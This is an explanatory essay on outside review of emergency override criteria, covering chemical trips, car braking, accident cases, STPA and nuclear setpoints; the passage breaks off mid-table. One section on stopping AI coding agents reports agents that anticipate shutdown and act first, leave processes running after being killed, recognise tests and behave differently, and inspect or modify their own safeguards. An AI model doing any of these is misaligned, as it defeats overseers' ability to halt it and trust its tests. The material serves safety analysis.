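# Outside Review of the Criteria for Emergency Override of Automated Systems

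## What is an emergency override criterion, and what does outside review of it mean?

An emergency override transfers control from a person to a machine, or from a machine to a person, when something has gone badly wrong. For example, a nuclear reactor shuts itself down regardless of what its staff are doing, a safety officer destroys a rocket that has left its course, or a government orders a company to take an AI model offline. Each override has, or should have, an override criterion, which is the written or programmed rule that specifies which conditions trigger the override, what it does and how it ends.

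Outside review means that people who do not work for the designer or the operator (the organisation that runs the system and profits from doing so) examine such a rule. Neither the designer nor the operator can choose these reviewers at will.

Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* defines an emergency by three conditions: recovery is complicated, failure to recover may end in an accident, and the time left is critically short. The shortage of time is why a criterion is needed. Nobody can weigh the evidence while a vessel is about to burst, so somebody has to weigh it months or years earlier and write down the result. An outside reviewer examines that earlier judgement.

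### Control can pass in either direction

A car with automatic emergency braking takes control from the driver and brakes by itself if its sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver fails to brake. The American standard, which the federal road-safety agency NHTSA amended in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires the system to work against a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and against a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off. But the standard does not define "imminent", and it lets the manufacturer decide when the car brakes, provided the car does not touch the target in track tests. Much of the criterion is therefore in the carmaker's software rather than the published rule.

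*Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) proposed a general principle for overrides of this kind, that the human stays in charge until the risk becomes "grave." The automation would then step in only to return to a safe state, after a warning if there is time.

An emergency-stop button moves control the other way. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case, because the danger is plain to see and anyone can press the button without expertise or permission. Even then, people may fail to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area transit station and lay caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the machine.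 The man died ten days later. Perez points out that people also press the button without cause because it is within everyone's reach, and that the sudden halt can injure riders.

### The parts of a criterion

Most criteria are more complicated than a red button. In an invented example, chemicals react and give off heat in a steel vessel that normally runs at about 40 bar, forty times atmospheric pressure. If the cooling fails, the pressure climbs. At 44 bar an alarm calls the human controller. At 48 bar the vessel shuts itself down, which process engineers call a trip. At 52 bar a mechanical relief valve opens. Training slides in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) show the same order of defences, with the person first, then the automatic shutdown, then the mechanical device.

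The 48 bar figure, the sensors and the pair of valves come from a worked example in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* by the safety consultant Fan Ye (2020). The other settings are made up.

| Part of the criterion | Setting on the invented vessel |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Gas pressure inside the vessel |
| Threshold | 48 bar |
| Persistence | The reading stays at or above 48 bar for two seconds |
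| Agreement | At least two of three pressure sensors |
| Action | Two valves close on the feed pipe; either one alone stops the flow |
| Blocking condition | The trip is off during the yearly strength test, when the vessel holds only water |
| Cancellation | Nobody can cancel a shutdown that has begun |
| Resumption | Pressure is below 35 bar, an engineer has found the cause, and the plant manager signs |

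Each line reflects a decision that somebody could have made differently. The first is what to measure, and the measured quantity is often a stand-in for the thing that matters. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, calls for measurement to be as direct as possible. In its example of a stirred reaction, a sensor on the stirrer should measure torque rather than shaft speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades keeps turning while the mixture overheats.

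The threshold has to be far enough above normal operating levels that ordinary swings do not reach it, and far enough below the bursting point that the valves have time to close. Requiring the reading to persist for two seconds filters out momentary blips, but in a real surge it leaves two seconds less to close the valves. Requiring sensors to agree protects against a faulty one.

HSE warns that the devices that carry out the action, such as valves, are frequently the least reliable part of a trip, which is a reason to fit two. Even if these devices work, the action may not make the vessel safe. Closing the feed does not remove the chemicals already inside. Some reactions need emergency cooling or an injection of a substance that stops them, and those measures depend on power and supplies that the same accident may have knocked out.

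The blocking condition can make a sound criterion stop working without anyone noticing, since a trip that staff switch off for a test protects nobody if they forget to switch it back on. (Plant engineers often call switching off a trip an "override", which is nearly the reverse of the meaning here; "bypass" is clearer.) HSE expects a plant to have procedures for authorising, recording and reviewing every bypass. It also says that a trip should not reset itself without good justification. If the trip on the vessel reset itself when the pressure fell, the feed valves would reopen and the chemicals would flow back in while the cooling was still broken.

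Rules for AI are least complete on when operation may resume after a stop. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven, none of which fully covered resumption.

### Missed and needless overrides

A criterion can go wrong in two ways. In a missed override, the emergency is real but the override does not act. For example, the pressure passes 48 bar and the valves stay open. In a needless override, the valves shut when nothing is wrong with the vessel. Engineers call this a spurious trip. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* classes the equipment faults that cause spurious trips as "safe" failures, and those that may prevent the system from acting when required as "dangerous" failures.

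The two errors differ in how easily people notice them. Everyone on the site knows about a needless shutdown within seconds. But nobody notices that a valve has rusted open until someone tests it or the plant needs it to close. The staff therefore learn a lot from ordinary experience about needless overrides and very little about missed ones.

The term "safe" also understates the harm of needless trips. According to Ye, they reduce production, require people to investigate and restart the plant, with new chances of error each time, and erode trust until somebody bypasses the system. A series of needless overrides can therefore lead to the system missing an override that is needed.

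Lowering one error usually raises the other. If the vessel trips at 45 bar instead of 48, it will catch a fast surge sooner, but it will also shut down on harmless swings. Shortening the persistence time has the same effect. If any one of the three sensors can trip the vessel, all three must fail before an emergency goes unnoticed, but a single false high reading stops production. By Ye's formulas, needless trips are then three times as frequent as with a lone sensor. If all three must agree, false alarms become rare, but one dead sensor leaves the vessel unprotected.

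The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting, which tolerates one faulty sensor of either sort. The refining-industry magazine PTQ (2024) presents it as addressing both errors, while simpler arrangements mainly reduce one. On Ye's simplified formula, the remaining errors come almost entirely from faults that affect several sensors at once. Voting also protects only against faulty sensors. If 48 bar is the wrong threshold, the system will still use it even when all three sensors work correctly.

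Carmakers and NHTSA have long disagreed about how strict this trade-off is for automatic braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, told NHTSA that a car that must never touch the target has to brake earlier and will brake for nothing more often. In the group's simulation of one test, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car had 0.35 seconds to respond, which the group said was faster than a driver following behind could react. NHTSA called the concern speculative and said that braking for an obstacle that isn't there is an engineering failure, not something the standard requires. But it also conceded that it had too little data to quantify such braking, that its analysis assumed the rate would stay the same as in existing cars, and that its two tests for false activation were not comprehensive.

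Both sides can be right. With a given sensor, an earlier trigger means fewer missed overrides but more needless ones. A better sensor can reduce both, so the dispute becomes whether carmakers will have one in time. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA moved some way towards the carmakers' view of the timetable by proposing to shift the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It also asked the public for data on false-positive braking. The proposal does not settle the dispute, because the shortcoming it cites is mostly missed overrides rather than needless ones. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light.

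### Five kinds of checking

Different kinds of people may have checked the vessel's shutdown system before an outside reviewer arrives, and it is easy to mistake one kind of check for another.

The designer's engineers first test the system themselves by feeding a false high pressure to the sensors and checking whether the valves close. They know the system better than anyone and will find crossed wires, slow valves and faulty software, especially if they test the whole chain from pipe to valve under the conditions of a real trip, as HSE recommends. But they will struggle to find their own mistaken assumptions. If they believe that a cooling failure is the fastest way for pressure to rise, they will test for that, and any faster cause they never thought of will be missing from both the design and the test plan.

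Internal audits are done by the operator's employees who are not on the design team. They compare what people do with what the procedures require, and so find problems such as a bypass that was never removed, an overdue test, or a threshold that drifted from 48 to 49 bar without a signature. They normally take the criterion itself as given. They also ultimately report to the management that pays for every shutdown.

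Certification means that somebody vouches that a product meets a published standard. It works well for comparing similar products. But a certificate for a sensor covers only the sensor, and HSE cautions that using certified parts does not remove the need to confirm that the whole safety function is reliable enough. For example, a certified sensor at the end of a blocked pipe will miss the surge. Certification also doesn't always involve an outsider. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-press article on the braking delay, reports the agency's concern that manufacturers may be unable to "self-certify" in time.

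A regulator's approval is a legal decision that the system may run. Regulators can demand documents and refuse permission, which no auditor can do. They will find missing evidence and broken rules, but they mainly look for what the rules mention. The same limit applies where a regulator tests products without approving them beforehand, as with American cars. The braking standard does not assess when the brakes come on, and NHTSA leaves most needless braking to defect investigations and recalls after the cars are on the road.

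Outside review examines the criterion itself. Reviewers ask why it uses pressure and not temperature, who chose 48 bar and on what evidence, and what happened the last ten times the vessel tripped. They can compare the answers with practice at other plants and question assumptions that everyone on the site has stopped noticing. They cannot find anything the operator has hidden or never recorded, and a correct finding changes nothing unless somebody has a duty to act on it. Specialists from a regulator or certification body also carry out outside review when they examine the reasons for the threshold and were appointed by someone other than the operator.

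### Why bring in outsiders?

The main argument for outside review is that a needless shutdown loses the operator a day's production, while workers and neighbours bear much of the loss if the vessel fails to shut down and bursts. An operator that sets its own criterion therefore has a reason to prefer 48 bar to 45, and a longer persistence time to a shorter one. This can happen even when the operator acts in good faith, because needless shutdowns appear in the accounts every year, while a manager may never see a missed shutdown in a whole career.

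The braking dispute fits the pattern, since the carmakers were the ones who stressed the dangers of needless braking. On the other side, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the postponement "an unnecessary delay" that puts road users in further danger, as the motoring journalist Jerry Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Having an interest doesn't make either party wrong about the engineering, but it is a reason to hesitate before letting either one set the criterion alone.

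The harms do not divide as neatly as the argument suggests. An explosion ruins the operator too, and needless overrides sometimes harm strangers. Land Line describes a federal investigation into 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked for no obstacle, in some cases stopping in a traffic lane with other vehicles behind them. Insiders can also lean towards caution. Ye complains that safety engineers are preoccupied with the chance that a trip will fail to act and often ignore the rate of needless trips, although the process-industry standard requires them to specify a maximum. A reviewer who assumes that a stricter setting is always safer would make the same mistake.

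One objection to outside review is that outsiders know the system less well. Much of what matters at a plant is specific to that plant. HSE mentions a type of level gauge that misreads when the density of the liquid changes, and pairs of shut-off valves that can jam because of liquid trapped between them. Someone who has run the vessel for ten years may know about such problems when a visitor with a week and a stack of drawings may not. An ill-informed reviewer can do harm, for instance by insisting on a threshold so low that the vessel trips every month and the night shift eventually bypasses the trip. The same worry arises with AI. Perez treats the question of whose knowledge should count as central to a dispute in June 2026, when a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

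This objection is strong for some parts of a criterion and weak for others. To judge where a sensor should sit, a reviewer needs years of familiarity with the plant or help from someone who has it. A reviewer needs much less expertise to ask whether anybody wrote down a reason for 48 bar, how often staff bypassed the trip last year, or who may order a restart. Insiders know the plant better, but they still have a stake in the answers. The objection is therefore a reason to give outsiders the plant's records and time with its engineers, although a reviewer who relies on the operator for access may find it hard to stay independent.

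## How does a reviewer test whether a trigger is set in the right place?

Suppose the operator of the invented vessel gives a reviewer access to its records and a few weeks with its engineers. She has to judge whether 48 bar, held for two seconds on two of three sensors, is the right point to shut off the feed. Working in roughly this order, she would list everything that could drive the pressure up, find the pressure beyond which the vessel is unsafe, and recompute the margin between that limit and the threshold. She would then check the sensors and the logic, whether the shutdown finishes in time, and what could block or cancel it. Somebody has to repeat the review after every change to the plant and every time the trip fires.

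### Listing the hazards and finding the limit

If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody computes a margin for it, and the omission affects every later step. This happened at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where a reactor exploded in November 2024. The CSB, the independent US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the events in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026).

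A vent valve on the plant's Reactor 6 stuck shut while steam was heating a batch of sugar syrup. The gas could not escape, and as the reactor grew hotter, the sugar broke down faster and gave off more heat and gas. The emergency relief system opened fifteen minutes after the valve stuck. It was set to open at 75 pounds per square inch (about 5 bar), the highest setting the vessel's rating allowed. The pressure dipped, then climbed to 237 pounds per square inch, and the reactor burst three minutes after the relief system opened. Two people died when the blast collapsed the control room on them.

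The relief system had the right threshold and, as far as the CSB could tell, worked as its designers intended. But it needed to be four times larger to handle the breakdown of the sugar, which nobody at the plant knew could react so violently. In a 2008 hazard study, the team listed a blocked vent valve as a cause of high pressure and the relief system as a safeguard, but did not list the breakdown of sugar as a cause. In 2012 the plant's owner tested the ingredients of a different product and saw a steep rise in temperature and pressure. It fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made that product but did not investigate further. When it installed Reactor 6 in 2021, it copied the relief system of an older reactor without any record of the reasoning behind the original design.

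For the invented vessel, the reviewer wants to know the fastest way the pressure can rise and whether anyone has established this in a laboratory. If the plant copied a setting from somewhere else, she traces it to its first use and checks that the original reason for it still applies.

The reviewer also needs to know the vessel's pressure limit. Suppose the maker rates the vessel for 52 bar, so the relief valve opens at that pressure. The steel would probably hold at a higher pressure, as Reactor 6's did for a few minutes, but a criterion shouldn't depend on that.

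### Adding up the margin and the time

Between the threshold and the limit there are 4 bar, and the shutdown cannot use all of them. Say the sensors may read half a bar low, and the chemicals already inside push the pressure up by another 1 bar after the feed stops. That leaves 2.5 bar for the pressure to climb while the shutdown takes effect. (Nuclear plants have a formal method for combining errors of this kind.)

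The reviewer then checks that detection, decision and action together take less time than the emergency takes to do harm. On the vessel, the reading has to persist for two seconds, the logic takes half a second, and the valves take three and a half seconds to close, a total of six seconds.

| | Cooling failure | Double dose of one ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in pressure | 0.3 bar per second | 0.6 bar per second |
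| Time until the 2.5 bar is gone | 8.3 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Time the shutdown needs | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Result | 2.3 seconds to spare | 1.8 seconds too late |

The designers chose 48 bar to handle a cooling failure, and it works for that, but they never considered a double dose. To cover it, the plant could lower the threshold to 46.9 bar, which would cause more needless shutdowns. It could drop the two-second persistence, which would leave a margin of 0.1 bar but let any momentary reading above the threshold stop production. It could also buy faster valves or fit a device that makes a double dose impossible. The reviewer has to show that the present setting fails for a double dose, but she doesn't have to choose among these remedies.

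The same calculation applies to people. The alarm at 44 bar is meant to let the human controller step in before the trip acts, but in a cooling failure the pressure rises from 44 to 48 bar in about 13 seconds. Hardly anyone could find the cause and fix it in that time, so the reviewer should not count the alarm as protection against this hazard. Where a criterion relies on a person, she should ask for measured reaction times, because assumed ones, such as those aircraft designers have to use for pilots, may be far too short.

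People can also use up a generous amount of time. At Louisville, the explosion came 18 minutes after the valve stuck. The plant's procedures called for evacuation if the pressure or temperature exceeded its safe limit, but according to the CSB, no alarm marked those limits and staff had too little training to understand what exceeding them meant. Six people were still in the control room, 40 feet from the reactor, trying to work out what was wrong with it.

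### How likely must an emergency be before the system acts?

The margin determines the highest threshold the vessel can tolerate. How far below that the trigger should be set depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Let p be the probability that an emergency is real, given what the sensors show. Call the cost of a needless override Cf and the cost of a missed one Cm, and treat a justified override as costless. Doing nothing then costs p × Cm on average, and acting costs (1 − p) × Cf. Acting is cheaper when

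p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If missing a needed shutdown is 99 times as bad as shutting down needlessly, the break-even probability is 1%. The vessel should therefore shut down when there is a 2% chance that a shutdown is needed, even though 98 in 100 such shutdowns would be unnecessary.

Assuming that a justified shutdown causes no loss makes little difference here. If it also causes a loss of 1 unit, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 1.01%. Whether the shutdown works matters more. If closing the feed prevents the disaster only half the time, the break-even probability roughly doubles, because acting now prevents less harm on average.

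To find the pressure at which the chance of a real surge is 1%, the reviewer needs to know how often a reading of, say, 47 bar has been the start of one. Real surges are rare, so there will be few records, and she will have to rely on models and on data from other plants.

Rarity also means that most triggers can be false alarms even when the system is accurate. Suppose that one in 10,000 checks of the vessel falls in a real emergency, and that the system catches 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary checks. In a million checks, it will catch 99 of 100 emergencies and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of the triggers are real, so the staff see about ten needless shutdowns for every justified one. Catching every emergency would barely change that percentage, but cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 50%.

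A trip that is wrong ten times out of eleven is still well worth having if a needless shutdown does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 99. At those values, a shutdown is justified when the chance of a real emergency is above 1%, and here it averages 9%. But a reading of 48 bar is weaker evidence than one of 51, and the chance must be above 1% even at the weakest reading that trips the vessel. Staff also have to live with the needless shutdowns, so the earlier warning about bypasses applies fully.

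*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies could make a similar mistake when they monitor their own AI agents. Over months, staff might remove the monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, with each removal seeming sensible. But even a good rule for a rare emergency will usually have caught nothing real, so the reviewer should ask why the plant or company removed a rule and whether anyone estimated how often it should have fired.

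### Sensors that fail together

In theory, two-out-of-three voting misses far fewer real surges than a single sensor. If each sensor misses 1% of real surges and the sensors fail independently, at least two will miss the same surge about 0.03% of the time. The vote's miss rate is therefore about 33 times lower than a single sensor's.

Now suppose that a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three sensors or a technician who calibrated them all wrongly. Then all three miss together 0.1% of the time, and the remaining independent failures bring the total to about 0.12%. Voting is now only eight times better than a single sensor, and adding a fourth sensor on the same pipe would hardly help. The reviewer therefore spends more time on what the sensors share, such as a pipe, power supply, manufacturer, software or maintenance crew, than on the reliability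 figure in the sensor's brochure.

She does the same for the valves. If each of the two fails to close 2% of the time, and a tenth of the failures are again shared, both fail about 0.23% of the time. That is nearly twice the figure for the sensors, so a review of the voting logic alone would have missed the larger part of the problem.

Copies of a software system can have nearly everything in common. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that every car in a self-driving fleet has the same computer driver. A faulty update, or a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, could cause hundreds of cars to fail at once, which seldom happens with human drivers. Forecasts that treat each car's failures as independent would then be badly wrong.

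### What a clean test record proves

A clean test record puts only an upper limit on a trip's failure rate, though operators often cite one to answer doubts about the trip. If the vessel's trip has worked in all 300 tests, its failure rate is probably below about 1%, because a trip with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the rate below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. To demonstrate the 0.12% calculated for the sensors, the plant would need some 2,500 clean tests, which would take more than two centuries at one test a month.

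Rarer harms are harder to test for. Koopman and Widen put the American road-death rate at about one per 74 million miles. By the same rule of thumb, a self-driving fleet would need to drive over 220 million miles without a death to show that it does better. When they wrote, in early 2024, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. Fleets have grown since, but earlier miles may no longer count after a major software update. The comparison should also use human drivers on similar roads, because the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest type of road and the most dangerous.

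The arithmetic holds only if each trial resembles a real emergency, and clean records mislead most when the trials do not. The Louisville plant had made the fatal product since at least 2012, including at least four batches made without trouble in Reactor 6 in the month before the explosion. None of those batches put any demand on the relief system, so neither they nor a thousand more like them could have tested whether it was large enough.

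### What blocks or cancels the override

Many overrides act only if certain conditions hold, and any of these conditions can block the override when it is needed, even if every part works. Thomas (2018) uses the crash of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw in 1993 as an example. To confirm that the aircraft was on the ground, its software held back the brakes and reverse thrust until it detected a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. The conditions made sense, because reverse thrust in the air can be fatal. But the aircraft landed in a crosswind, on one side first, and its wheels skimmed over a wet runway. The wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the reverse thrust nine seconds late, after the aircraft had used more than half of the runway. Two people died. Airbus later reduced the load condition from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

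For the vessel, the reviewer lists every condition that can hold back the trip and looks for an emergency in which one of them would do so. She also asks staff to simulate high pressure on the first day after the yearly strength test, to see whether they have switched the trip back on.

One protection can also defeat another. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, analyses the case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. That also trapped the gas. An unexpected reaction kept producing more of it, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. Both protections worked as designed, so a reviewer who checked each separately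 would probably have passed both.

### Reviewing again after every change

The reaction at Moerdijk was unexpected because scientists had once shown that the catalyst in the reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm it up. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody reviewed the change or repeated the test. Leveson adds that the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without explosions.

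An American environmental rule requires the plants it covers to review their hazards at least every five years and after any major change, and to resolve the problems before restarting. But the CSB notes that the rule does not cover many caramel-colouring processes, because regulators list dangerous substances by toxicity or flammability and mostly leave out what they may do when heated.

In AI, a change of this kind can happen overnight. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that replaces the model behind its coding agents but leaves the monitors tuned to the old one, so the same thresholds now apply to a different system. A sensible operator would reassess the thresholds when the model changes, much as Shell should have reassessed its process when the catalyst changed.

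Activations, including needless ones, deserve the same attention because each has already tested the system under real conditions. The reviewer compares what happened with the original calculations. If the valves took five seconds to close instead of three and a half, the margin in a cooling failure has shrunk from 2.3 seconds to 0.8, and the criterion needs another look even though the shutdown succeeded.

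### Looking for unsafe actions as well as broken parts

The parts that mattered at Warsaw and Moerdijk worked. Traditional hazard analysis tends to miss such cases because engineers who use it mainly ask what happens if a component breaks. Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the controls. Its central assumption, according to the *STPA Handbook* (2018), is that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

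An STPA team works in four steps. It first agrees which losses matter and which system states could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give orders, to what, and what information comes back. On the vessel, this includes the trip logic, the human controller and the manager who signs for a restart. Third, the team asks how each order could be unsafe. An order may be missing when the system needs it, or given when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or out of sequence, or it may stop too soon or last too long.

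Finally, the team looks for ways each unsafe order could come about. The controller may have good information and decide badly, or its information may be wrong or late. The order may never arrive, or it may arrive and have no effect because the process doesn't respond as everyone expected. The relief system at Louisville fits the last case. A team that had asked what would happen if the relief opened and the pressure kept rising might then have tested the sugar.

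The best practical comparison Leveson cites between STPA and the industry's usual method, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), took place at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team used HAZOP to examine part of it, going through the process with prompts such as "no flow". The team produced 436 actions but missed that a certain gas valve had to close whenever one of the plant's units tripped, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team found the problem, although according to Leveson it knew nothing about the fire and had only the information available before opening. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

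The last detail somewhat weakens the objection that outsiders know too little, although the STPA team could ask people who knew more. But the comparison covers only one plant and one fire, the STPA team did its work after the event, and Leveson developed the method that did better. She says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have weaknesses. Teikari, who reviewed hazard-analysis methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, also reported that STPA had found faults in some systems that older methods had missed. STPA seems a good addition to a review, but it is too early to say that it should replace other methods.

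### STPA and the order to stop an AI agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to loss of control over AI. They define this as when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They studied a coding agent used inside the company that developed it. They had no access to a real company, so they built a generic one from material published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

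In the model, either a software engineer or a safety team can give an order called "Kill Instance", which ends one running copy of the agent. This order can go wrong in much the same ways as the order to close the vessel's feed.

| How the order is unsafe | Vessel: close the feed | AI agent: end the running copy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Pressure passes 48 bar and the valves stay open | The agent produces harmful output and nobody ends it |
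| Needless | The valves close on a harmless swing | Somebody ends an agent that is working normally |
| Too late | The valves close after the pressure has passed 52 bar | The order comes after the harmful output |
| Too early | The feed stops halfway through a dose and leaves an unstable mixture | An engineer ends the copy before it is clear that it has stopped responding |
| Stopped too soon | The trip resets while the cooling is still broken | None listed |

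The gap in the bottom row is understandable, because killing a process is a single act with no duration. But somebody can start the agent again, and the seven control actions they analysed do not include a restart order. They do include a requirement that, in some circumstances, a company validate its safeguards before resuming. Perez found little about resumption in AI rules, so a reviewer might well want to add the restart as a separate order.

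Carlucci and colleagues' most useful finding is that an agent may work faster than people can notice and intervene, which they list as one of eight hazards. They say the delay in oversight must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, but the idea is the same as the vessel's time budget. Where companies have published a figure, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time. Monitoring also tends to happen after a session is over, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also identifies orders with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard to deal with, because AI and its human controllers can work at such different speeds.

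People cannot read much faster, so the practical remedy is to lengthen the time before harm occurs. Carlucci and colleagues suggest slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the reviewers catch up. The company uses the agent for its speed, which both measures reduce, so managers will be tempted to relax them.

The team generated about 250 ways the unsafe orders could arise and grouped them into about 30 types. Some would be familiar to a plant engineer, such as an approval procedure that takes so long that the order is useless. Others are specific to software. The order may reach the wrong copy of the agent. The agent may have started other processes that continue after it ends, or it may detect the coming shutdown and act first. Some shutdown methods work only if the program cooperates.

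They also take needless shutdowns seriously. Stopping an agent halfway through replacing a file may corrupt the file, and stopping one that has locked a shared resource may leave the resource locked. A false alarm also makes people slower to give or obey the next order. So shutting a system down whenever there is doubt can do harm with AI too, although damage to some files is usually minor compared with a real loss of control.

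One of the related methods showed that the published frameworks name an officer who may expand the use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody with matching authority to cut it back. The frameworks also mention a power to pause a model without specifying who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues note that such people may exist inside the companies. A reviewer could follow this up in an afternoon by asking for their names and what happens if a model needs to be cut back or paused in the middle of the night.

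Another team doing their study would have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. A language model proposed the 250 scenarios, and the team checked them but describes them as candidates. The team had no operating records, so it gives no probabilities and does not rank the hazards. A reviewer can therefore use STPA to identify which failures to put through the cost formula, but she has to find p, Cf and Cm elsewhere.

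### Where these methods fail

No method can find a hazard that depends on a fact nobody knows. A better list of questions might have led someone at Louisville to wonder about the sugar, but only a laboratory test could have answered the question. A reviewer should therefore distrust a list that looks complete and ask which entries rest on tests and which on belief, such as everyone's belief at Moerdijk that a runaway reaction was impossible.

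The cost formula has a different weakness, since people disagree about the costs for good reasons. Suppose the operator counts only its own losses from an explosion, and these are a third of the total. It will set Cm at 33 and get a break-even probability of about 3%, while the neighbours get 1%, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly. A single total also doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses, a result few people would accept.

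A reviewer can't settle such a dispute, but she can use the formula to work back from the trigger to the value judgment it implies. If the vessel trips only when an emergency is at least 5% likely, the operator is in effect treating a missed shutdown as 19 times as bad as a needless one. Most people who live near the plant could form an opinion about that ratio, even though very few could say whether 48 bar is the right trigger pressure.

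The hardest case is a system that behaves differently under test. With ordinary machinery, staff who know that a test is due on Monday may work a sticky valve loose on Friday, and the valve will pass. Unannounced tests mostly solve this, but systems that learn are harder to test. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, warn that machine-learning components may change their behaviour in unpredictable ways when the outside world changes. They also note that the usual safety argument in aviation relies on a human taking back control when the automation gets into difficulty, so it offers little help where the automation replaces one of the pilots.

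An AI agent that could recognise a test would be worse still, because 300 clean trials would be evidence only about how it behaves in trials. Unlike random failures, the failures of a system that adapts to its tests might be concentrated in the gaps in the test plan. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that one of their methods assumes that nothing in the system is deliberately working against the controls. They also report that OpenAI acknowledges its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and might try to modify them.

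The reviewer's best course is to rely as little as possible on the agent's good behaviour. She can test ways of stopping it that don't need its cooperation, such as cutting its network connection, revoking its passwords or shutting down the machines it runs on, and measure how long each takes. These tests give much the same kind of evidence as closing a valve. They don't show whether anyone will notice in time that the agent needs stopping. For that she still depends on monitors whose record comes partly from tests that the agent may have recognised as tests.

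## How are automatic shutdown criteria reviewed at nuclear plants?

American regulations require nuclear plants to do much of what the reviewer of the invented vessel did. A plant must set the limits that keep its physical barriers intact and choose trip thresholds, or setpoints, that trigger a shutdown before it reaches those limits. It must also give its reasons to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can refuse the licence. The rule dates from 1968, and engineers and regulators still disagree about parts of the method for meeting it.

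### How a reactor trips itself

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as coolant pressure, temperature and neutron level, which tracks the reactor's power. Several separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure each quantity, and the system typically acts when two of four channels pass a threshold. In a pressurised water reactor, electrically powered mechanisms hold the control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the system cuts power to these mechanisms and the rods drop in under their own weight, absorbing neutrons and stopping the chain reaction within a few seconds. This doesn't require approval from the control room, but operators can also shut the reactor down by hand.

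A trip stops the chain reaction but not all of the heat. Radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, and just after shutdown it produces 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power. Other automatic systems must therefore keep water moving through the core. Fuel can melt even after a successful trip, as it did at Three Mile Island.

### From a safety limit to a setpoint

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* rule (10 CFR 50.36) starts from safety limits, which are set on important quantities to protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a plant has an automatic trip for one of these quantities, the setpoint must be "so chosen that automatic protective action will correct the abnormal situation" before the reactor exceeds the limit.

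The plant's engineers first simulate accidents, assuming that the automatic shutdown, or trip, starts at a particular reading and takes a certain time to work. They calculate the worst values that pressure, temperature and other quantities would reach, and check them against the safety limits. The reading they assumed is called the analytical limit. It often applies to a different quantity from the safety limit it protects. For example, engineers cannot directly measure the temperature of the fuel in a pressurised water reactor, so they protect the fuel by setting limits on quantities they can measure.

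The engineers then subtract the instrument error. Suppose that in a hypothetical reactor that normally runs at 155 bar, the sensor may be wrong by 1.2 bar, drift between calibrations may add 0.9 bar, and the calibration equipment may be wrong by 0.8 bar. These errors are random and independent, so they are rarely all in the same direction. Engineers therefore combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.7 bar, rather than by simply adding them, which would give 2.9 bar. If the sensor also always reads 0.3 bar low, they add that in full, for a total of 2 bar.

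| Step | Pressure in the invented reactor |
|---|---|
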